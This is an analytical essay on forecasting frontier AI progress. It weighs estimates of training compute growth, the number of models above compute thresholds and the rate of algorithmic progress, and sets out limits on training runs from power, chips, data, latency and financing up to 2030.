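The largest site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats 100 days as a typical length for a frontier training run and assumes that developers achieve 20–60% of a chip's peak speed. Under those assumptions, a run using the whole site and 16-bit arithmetic could total 2.6×10^27 to 7.7×10^27 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4's training compute would reach about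 4×10^27 FLOP by the same date. A run that kept to the old trend was therefore physically possible, but the site's size doesn't show that anyone carried one out.

The largest known run is therefore a minimum for the true frontier, apart from errors in its own estimate. It can show that a ceiling was too low, as Grok 3 did for the 2022 projection, but not that a ceiling has held or that growth has fallen below a floor. A forecaster could use a developer's total computing capacity as an upper limit on the size of its hidden runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this capacity for five leading developers. The limit will usually be loose, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments.

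### Reinforcement learning and inference

Even a complete record of training runs would cover a shrinking part of what makes models capable. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was nevertheless a more capable flagship, so a forecaster who assumed that a better model needs at least as much training compute as its predecessor would have been wrong about it. Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably not repeat this decline in compute.

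A change in method partly explains the acceleration in AI capabilities. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. These models also use more compute for inference, the work of running a finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's trend for training compute stayed at 5x a year throughout, so it did not indicate that capabilities would accelerate.

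Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for leaving out the two AlphaGo outliers of 2017. Those systems spent most of their compute generating games to learn from, and a language model that learns from its own attempts at problems uses compute in much the same way. As this kind of training grows, the two systems look more like early examples of it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems through long tasks of many steps) had grown 4.6x in a year. Computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6x. The same amount of nominal computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. An upper bound on the number of chips or their raw speed would not include that gain. The comparison covers only one year, so it is unclear whether the gap will last.

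Some uses are growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000x in a year, which no budget could support for long.

Training compute is still the right series for some questions. For example, regulators need to know how many models will pass the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Forecasting what AI systems can do also requires data on the compute used for inference and reinforcement learning, but neither has a long enough record to show how much its growth varies.

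### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 gave ranges for the number of large models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total AI compute, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% confidence interval of 103 to 306.

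Kumar and Manning use a growth rate of 4.1x a year for total compute, which is a weighted average of two conflicting figures. Compute for the training runs in their data had grown 6.3x a year, while a separate forecast gave 3.4x for all AI compute. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and say that this choice was subjective.

In a further check on 2020 to 2023, all 24 observed counts fell inside the method's 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence than a hindcast because the model's parameters were set using the same years.

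The forecast for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list already had 33 by the middle of that year, so the lower bound held, assuming that the list's less certain entries are correct. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, which would bring the total to 55, but the list ends too early to test the upper bound. Reaching the lower bound of 103 models by the end of 2028 would take another 20 a year, only slightly more than the pace of early 2025.

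The other forecast, in Epoch AI's study of compute thresholds, assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6x a year. It predicts about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80. Epoch AI describes these as plausible extremes but attaches no probability to them, so nobody can score their coverage. In backtests, the method's predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 8.5 across four thresholds when made from 2019 data, and by 5 when made from 2022 data.

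Only three models have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That is well below the number projected for the start of 2027, even in the conservative scenario. But most models released since mid-2025 have no estimate, so the shortfall could reflect missing data as easily as slow growth. It may never be possible to check the forecasts unless developers disclose more.

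The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, when Kumar and Manning expect 12 to 38 models above 10^26 FLOP. They differ more for the end of 2027, when Epoch AI's median is 80 and Kumar and Manning's is 47, with a 95th percentile of 81. Both teams used the same database and published about a month apart. Their different assumptions about growth and about how developers divide their compute were enough to put Epoch AI's median near the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval within three years.

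## Measured progress in algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They know roughly how much compute developers used and how well the resulting models performed, and they attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the extra compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity growth the same way, by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Both figures are residuals, so they also include the effects of any unmeasured causes.

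### Calculating the residual

A simple version assumes that a model's capability score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its effective compute:

S = b × (ln C + a)

Here C is training compute, a is the log of the efficiency gained since some starting date, and b is the number of points a model gains when log compute rises by 1. If the best score grows by s points a year and compute grows at a log rate g, algorithms must be improving at a log rate of

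s/b − g

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the slope b at about 6.5 points for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has lately risen 14 points a year at the frontier. If compute grew 5x a year over the same period, a log rate of 1.61, algorithmic progress was 14/6.5 − 1.61 = 0.54, or 1.7x a year. If the largely undisclosed compute behind the best models didn't grow at all, the same calculation gives 2.15, or 8.6x a year. A slope of 5 points would raise the first figure from 1.7x to 3.3x.

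Unmeasured improvements in data also end up in the residual, the gain that growth in compute doesn't explain. Suppose a developer uses 4x more compute each year, improves its algorithms 2x a year, and buys better training data that helps as much as another 1.5x of compute each year. After two years, its model performs as well as one trained with the old algorithms and data on 144 times the original compute. Compute grew 16x, which leaves 9x, or 3x a year. A researcher with no measure of data quality would attribute the full 3x a year to algorithms, although they contributed only 2x.

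If the data then stops improving, measured progress drops to 2x a year, even though the developer's researchers are improving algorithms as fast as before. A forecaster who had taken 3x a year as a minimum would expect a gain of at least 243x over the next five years, but the actual gain would be 32x.

The distortion can also go the other way if the developers with the most compute buy the best data. A statistical fit then attributes some of the benefit of data to compute, which makes b too high and the residual too low.

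Anson Ho, who has led several studies of algorithmic progress, thinks better data may account for most of what those studies measured. In a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, he notes that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily filtered and often synthetic data, and that leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. He therefore prefers the term "software progress". The evidence on the split is weak. When he and his colleagues tried to separate the two sources, most of the gain came from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

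### The main estimates

The earliest estimates come from image recognition. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, fell 44x in seven years. That is about 1.7x a year, which is slower than later estimates, and a well-known forecast went wrong by relying on it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

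The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

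That interval is 1.8x to 6.3x per year. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x for the same study, recalculated with updated data, while the central estimate stayed at about 3x. A ceiling set at 6.3x would have risen tenfold because of the data update, without new evidence that progress had sped up.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* drew on more varied evidence, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Its main method gives algorithmic progress of about 6x a year, with 95% intervals that run from 2x to 50x across model families. An ordinary regression gives 20x (7x to 40x), and direct comparisons between models give about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x. The choice of method alone can therefore more than triple the estimate.

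The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line, and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines, with weights the author chose by judgement.

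Another approach is to separate the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and fitted

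log-odds = constant + b × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures how much models of the same size improved across the whole field. Dividing it by b and raising ten to the result converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. Between the first and last of the three periods, the effect was 0.692 and b was 0.789, so shared progress was equivalent to a 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5x, increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

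| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 1.7x | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 2.5x | 1.4–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, as first published | Language pre-training | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5x | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2–50x (95%) |
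| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 16–60x | – |

Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all of training is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

### Different definitions or faster progress?

The later estimates are mostly higher. Much of the difference comes from what each study measures, though algorithms may also be improving faster.

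Studies of pre-training leave out all the improvements developers make to a model afterwards. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from 10x more pre-training compute. Including that one-time gain in a study that covers two years would multiply the study's yearly rate of algorithmic progress by 3.2.

Matching an existing capability is also easier than reaching a new one. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually don't count the larger model's compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't help a developer build the first model at a new level of capability.

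On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50x among major developers and nearly 8,000x when they included smaller developers. Both figures are far above the 7.5x for shared progress. Among the top-scoring models, by contrast, compute explained 77% of performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

Luck also raises estimates of progress in studies that follow record-setting models. Within a single company, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. With that much variation, releasing more models tends to produce new records even if typical efficiency stays the same.

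Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress can be absurdly high when they compare models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. If that reduction repeated every month for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

A real change in the rate should show up when one study applies the same definition to different periods. The "Secret Sauce" regression allows a rough check. The period effect was 0.702 in the middle period and 0.692 in the last, which would suggest that shared progress stopped after the middle period, but the standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13 are too large to establish this. The result provides no evidence of acceleration, though the study excludes reasoning models, where progress may have been fastest.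 Ho thinks progress may have sped up since post-training became more important, but he isn't sure.

### Why compute scale matters

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT measured the gains from individual innovations. They then checked whether these gains add up to the 22,000x total efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

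Their first experiments used a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They changed one part of its design or training at a time, such as the optimiser that updates the network, and measured the compute needed to reach the same error on unseen text. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to Transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. This is smaller than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains, because some improvements overlap.

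They then included published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better datasets (about 3x), better ways of splitting text into units (1.6x) and mixture-of-experts designs (2x), which use only part of the network for each word. The combined gain from tested and untested improvements was about 76x, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The second set of experiments tested whether the gains grow with scale. The researchers trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with older components at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each type they fitted

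error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the error that no model can eliminate. A higher α means that error falls faster as compute increases. They found an α of 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the older Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. The improvements made to Transformers since 2017 therefore barely changed α, but the switch from LSTMs raised it by more than a third.

With different values of α, the gain from switching can't be a fixed multiple. Setting the two errors equal shows that it grows in proportion to

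C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where C is the compute given to the old design. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reduce the avoidable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Extending the curves gives about 77x at the compute levels of 2017.

The gain from a second innovation also depends on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers use most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study showed that they should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They put it at 3.7x at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. For the same correction, their formula gives about 46x at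 10^25 FLOP. They caution that nobody knows how many developers had followed the earlier advice.

At 2023 compute levels, the gains they can account for come to about 3,360x:

| Source of the gain | Size | Share of the log gain | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else included | 2.6x | 12% | No |

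An earlier version of the study accounted for a gain of 6,930x, including a scale-dependent factor of 2,700x. The revision halved the total but left the scale-dependent share of the log gain almost unchanged, at 88%. In both versions, two innovations account for nearly all of the explained progress. The revised total is below 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Better data, untested innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

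The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. The 95% intervals for α are no wider than ±0.001, but they measure only the fit within the tested range. When the researchers changed the gap between the two values of α by 25% while holding the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs could shrink the gap. For example, researchers long thought that a simpler optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers, until others found that the right settings removed most of the difference.

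The total is therefore very uncertain. The finding that gains grow with scale is better supported, because the gap was already widening within the tested range. An earlier study of speech models also found that error fell faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs.

### Why one rate can't bound progress at every scale

If gains depend on scale, developers with different budgets progress at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT findings as about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, which compound to about 8x and 98x over five years. A lower bound for a small developer therefore has to be below the frontier rate, and an upper bound for a large developer has to be above the small-scale rate.

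The MIT researchers estimate that the gain from algorithms at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20x over a decade, less than the 32x they give for hardware improvement under Moore's law. A university lab working at that scale could correctly report slow algorithmic progress in the same years that a frontier developer measured fast progress.

The rate also depends on the older design used for comparison. In a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. A forecaster could be right that progress relative to LSTMs will continue at 63% a year, even though developers who already use Transformers would get no further gain.

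That 63% growth also requires compute to keep growing 4.1x a year, as the MIT study assumes. The gain is a power of compute, so its logarithmic growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slowed to 2.5x a year, the 63% would fall to about 37%. A forecaster who lowered compute growth but kept the 63% would project effective compute growth of 4.1x a year (2.5 × 1.63) instead of 3.4x (2.5 × 1.37). After five years, the intended lower bound would be too high by a factor of 2.4.

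Part of the measured progress therefore comes from growth in compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the earlier version of the MIT results to isolate the part that doesn't depend on scale. That part is 2.6x over 2012–2023, a log rate of only 0.09 a year. This is too low to use as a general minimum, since it excludes most improvements in data and post-training, and a new design can help even at a fixed scale. But it shows how far the rate could fall if compute stopped growing and researchers found nothing comparable to the Transformer.

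Small experiments can't rule out large gains later, so an upper bound based on them may be too low. A method that looks useless in small experiments may become valuable with more compute, and developers may discover such a method only after paying for a large training run.

### Evidence from recent models

All the scaling experiments concern a change that began in 2017. To test whether compute had become more effective more recently, Mertens and colleagues let b differ between their three periods. If newer methods gave larger gains at larger scales, b should have risen.

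It did rise, from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but neither increase was statistically significant. The authors conclude that they have no evidence of a meaningful change. The test was too weak to rule one out, however. The standard error on the second increase was 0.193, so a 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than 80%. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers raised α by 39%, and a similar proportional rise in b would fit comfortably within that interval. (The two quantities aren't strictly comparable, because one describes prediction error and the other exam scores.)

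The same study gives very different rates when the authors split the sample by size. They fitted the regression separately to the smaller and larger half of 122 models from major developers. Applying their conversion formula to the published coefficients gives these gains over the same 1.6 years or so:

| Models | b | Period effect | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5x |
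| Major developers, smaller half | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7x |
| Major developers, larger half | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51x |

This doesn't confirm that larger models benefit more, because each half contains only 61 models and the effect for the smaller half has a standard error of 0.47, nearly twice the effect itself. The 51x figure also depends heavily on the low value of b, since the formula divides by it.

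Errors in the compute figures may be one reason that b is so low for large models, because noisy compute estimates make the fitted relationship between compute and performance look weaker than it is. For several proprietary models, the study used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that its authors describe as highly uncertain. These put GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run on its list. The overall conclusions held without these estimates, but the results split by model size may be more fragile.

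Differences between developers show that a residual attributed to algorithms can include other large effects. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Much of Microsoft's advantage may come from better data rather than better algorithms, since its Phi models are well known for being trained on synthetic data. The advantage may also reflect training data that resembles exam questions, in which case it would be smaller on other tasks.

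### When the model itself is wrong

Most estimates assume that better algorithms are equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption in their model of how AI could speed up AI research. They explain that scaling studies measure only how capabilities respond to more compute. Under this assumption, capabilities should respond to better algorithms in the same way, but the response may differ if the gains from algorithms depend on scale.

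They also acknowledge that their model may be misspecified in other ways. Their results depend heavily on the choice of rate. They assume that algorithms improve 3x a year and research effort grows 3x a year. AI progress would then keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%, but they estimate the actual increase at about 9%.

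If algorithms improve 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7% and the condition is met. The answer therefore depends on the choice of 3x, which looks cautious. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the same question differently and found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in its results, more than all its other inputs combined.

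### Whether a measured rate is a safe minimum

Forecasters sometimes treat a published rate as a minimum because it leaves out known improvements. That would be valid if every omission made the estimate too low, since an omission with a known direction can keep one side of a bound safe. But some omissions make it too high:

| What the estimate omits or mishandles | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|
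| Gains from post-training | Too low |
| Methods private to one developer, in estimates of shared progress | Too low |
| Compute of new models inferred from their benchmark scores | Too low |
| Compute used for post-training, when the estimate includes its benefits | Too high |
| Compute of the larger model used in distillation | Too high |
| Models tuned to do well on benchmarks | Too high |
| Better data, when the forecast is about algorithms | Usually too high |
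| Growth in compute, when gains depend on scale | Too high if compute growth slows |

Post-training improves models but also uses compute. Studies underestimate algorithmic progress if they ignore the benefits, and overestimate it if they count the benefits but not the compute. Many recent studies make both errors to some degree, because benchmark scores include the effects of post-training but public figures for its compute are scarce.

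Differences between developers can bias an estimate in either direction. If the largest developers also have the best methods, the fit overstates the contribution of compute and understates that of algorithms. If small models attract attention only when they are unusually efficient, the fit does the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist now at METR, argues that because of this kind of bias, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Ho calls this potentially devastating for his result.

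None of the recent estimates is presented as a lower bound. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls analyses built on 3x a year "overly conservative", but his own interval extends down to 2x. MIRI's author expects 20x in the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Gundlach and colleagues list innovations they didn't test, which would raise their total, and uncertainties in the extrapolation that could lower it.

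The lower ends of those two intervals are a better starting point for a minimum forecast than any central estimate. They would put the minimum at 2x a year with about 90% confidence, if the authors' judgement is well calibrated. Over five years, that compounds to 32x, compared with 100,000x at Ho's best guess of 10x a year. But the 2x figure is for frontier developers whose compute is still growing quickly, so a forecast that assumes compute will slow down needs a lower minimum for algorithms as well.

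## Limits from power, chips, money and data

In principle, a supply limit holds no matter how much growth rates change, because it depends on how much of a resource developers can obtain, not on past growth.

Electricity supply limits the size of a training run, whether compute has recently grown 2x or 10x a year. American power stations generated an average of 477 gigawatts (GW) in 2023. In its 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue, Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 GW. On the same assumptions, a run drawing all 477 GW would total about 1.6×10^31 FLOP.

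A ceiling this high rules out little in 2030, but it still gives a fairly early date for the end of the trend. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in 3.7 years and 1.6×10^31 FLOP in 6.4 years, so a ceiling 80 times higher delays the date by less than three years. The trend can't continue past about the end of 2031 unless chips keep getting more efficient after 2030 or developers find more power.

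### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030, with an 80% range for each:

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
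| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

A single campus could probably draw only 1 to 5 GW, so the largest runs would have to span several sites. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres.

The range for data is the widest. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, each about 0.8 of an English word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter, and under the Chinchilla rule the best dataset has about 20 tokens per parameter. A dataset of D tokens therefore supports a run of

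6 × D × D/20 = 0.3D² FLOP

Because D is squared, a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute.

Latency is the delay while chips finish one step and pass on the result. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order. The minimum length of a training run is therefore the time one batch takes multiplied by the number of batches. Developers can use fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain size, making a batch larger adds little to what the model learns from it.

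A training run needs all four resources, so the tightest limit sets its maximum compute. The range for the power limit is centred on 2×10^29 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's overall result.

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is less likely to fit within all four limits than within any one of them. If each range is a normal distribution on a log scale, power allows a run of this size about half the time, chips and data about four-fifths of the time each, and latency almost always. All four would allow it about a third of the time if they were independent, and about half the time if they rose and fell together. Epoch AI assumes some links between them in its model, such as a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production. It still calls runs of this size likely, and it chose conservative estimates of each supply.

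One valid limit is enough to set a ceiling on training compute, because any other limit could only lower it. But the claim that developers could carry out a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP holds only if no constraint would stop them, including any that the analysis left out. Epoch AI, for example, left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. Supply limits also can't set a minimum on growth, since developers may use less than they could get.

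### Growth rates inside the power limit

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4×10^25 FLOP and a 27 MW cluster. The larger run requires 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW.

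Both this figure and the estimate of supply depend on further forecasts:

| Input | Epoch AI's assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US data-centre capacity | 40 GW, growing 10–30% a year | Forecasts by utilities and analysts |
| Capacity for uses other than AI | 37 GW, growing 8% a year | Industry forecasts |
| Largest company's share of AI capacity | 33% | Chip holdings in early 2024 |
| Part of that share used for one run | 80% | Training compute keeps growing 4x a year |
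| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.28x a year | Trend since 2010 |
| Length of runs | 1.2x a year | Trend since 2010 |

Every figure except the largest company's share relies on a growth rate. The 80% figure assumes the same growth in training compute that the limit is meant to check, but this makes little difference. If training compute grew only 2x a year, the same reasoning would give 67%.

The growth of data centres matters far more, because AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave. At Epoch AI's central rate of 15% a year, total capacity reaches about 90 GW in 2030 and other uses take 60 GW. That leaves 30 GW for AI and about 8 GW for the largest run. The largest run gets about 3 GW if total capacity grows 10% a year, and 16 GW if it grows 20%. An error of five percentage points in a slow and apparently predictable growth rate can therefore double the limit or cut it by more than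 half.

Utilities' forecasts are an unstable basis for that rate. In 2022, Georgia Power said new data centres and factories meant it needed 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier.

The chip limit has a similar weakness. Chipmakers had too little capacity for making high-bandwidth memory and for advanced packaging, which joins that memory to processors. Based on recent expansions and company plans, Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, which compounds to between 5x and 64x over six years.

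Forecasters can get a firmer limit from a resource that grows slowly. Epoch AI also considered what would happen if TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, used all its most advanced factories for them. Epoch AI expected TSMC's output of silicon wafers, which it cuts into chips, to grow 5% to 20% a year, or 1.3x to 3x over six years. The resulting limit of 1×10^30 to 2×10^31 FLOP is looser than the main estimate, but it does not depend on how fast packaging expands.

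### Later evidence on power and chips

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends current trends to a training run of about 10^29 FLOP in 2030, using about 10 GW. That is half the compute of the 2024 estimate, but it takes more power. Run length could explain most of the difference, because a shorter run needs more chips working at once to reach the same compute. The 2024 calculation assumed runs of about 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, while *AI in 2030* reports that frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months.

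In a joint white paper, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They started from growth of 4x to 5x a year in training compute and adjusted for more efficient chips and longer runs. Their range can't serve as a supply limit because they forecast demand without modeling supply bottlenecks in detail, and they warned that the upper end may not be feasible. Epoch AI's central supply estimate of 8 GW falls inside the range, so power could plausibly limit training runs by 2030 if the trend in compute continues.

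The white paper also gives more than 100 GW as a plausible total capacity for the world's AI data centres by 2030. The claim that no training run will pass 4×10^30 FLOP before mid-2030 looked fragile when judged by growth rates alone, but the power estimates support it much more strongly. On the 2024 assumptions, a run of that size would need about 120 GW. Even if efficiency improved 1.4x a year, the recent rate for leading AI chips, it would need about 70 GW, or most of the world's AI capacity.

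Chip supply has grown faster than some recent figures implied. *AI in 2030* put growth in total installed AI compute at 2.3x a year, citing work on AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025), and noted that frontier training clusters had grown at a similar rate. But the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3x a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A ceiling on the largest site's capacity that assumed growth of 2.3x a year would have been too low by a factor of two within two years.

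Total supply also limits how many years the compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI compute. Suppose the compute used in the largest run grows 4.5x a year, runs stay the same length, and no run can use more than 26% of the total, the share assumed in 2024. If total compute grows 2.3x a year, the largest run reaches that share in 3.5 years. If total compute grows 3.3x a year, Epoch AI's more recent estimate, it reaches that share in 7.5 years. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the total.

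### Money

The 2024 study cited one plan of the scale it considered, a data centre called Stargate that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning for 2028 at a cost of up to $100 billion. Capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Spending has grown faster than the plans of 2024 suggested, but it is also harder to multiply from this level. If it grew 2.5x a year from $1 trillion, it would exceed the world's total annual wages, roughly $60 trillion, in about four and a half years.

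The largest cloud companies are becoming less able to pay for growth out of their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Further growth would then depend more on lenders and investors, whose willingness to fund it can change quickly.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI infrastructure. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of which lenders committed before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

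About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. The chip company Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.

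Most of the debt with this protection pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion lent without it pays 8.5%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get repaid first. A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, where Google has promised to cover some of the rent if the tenant can't pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main constraint in the near term. The Anthropic case supports that for 2026 but is weak evidence about 2030, because it covers one company whose annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. *AI in 2030* based its projection of AI revenues on growth of about 3x a year, which would have taken Anthropic to only about $14 billion by then. Lenders may be less generous once revenue growth returns to normal.

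The guarantees could also fail when lenders most need them. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might struggle to pay, the resale value of its chips would fall, and Broadcom and Google would lose business at the same time.

Spending would also have to be much higher. The Anthropic deals imply a cost of up to about $45 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings. At that price, a 10 GW cluster would cost as much as $450 billion, over twice the roughly $200 billion that *AI in 2030* projected.

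### Which limits can move

Some limits come from physics. A signal in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop connecting the main American data-centre hubs. Sites that train a model together need two such trips for every update to the model, so a 300-day run allows at most about 240 million updates. Epoch AI calculated that this would permit a run of 6×10^31 FLOP with 60 million tokens in each batch. More money can't make the signal travel faster, but the limit would rise if developers found a way to use larger batches.

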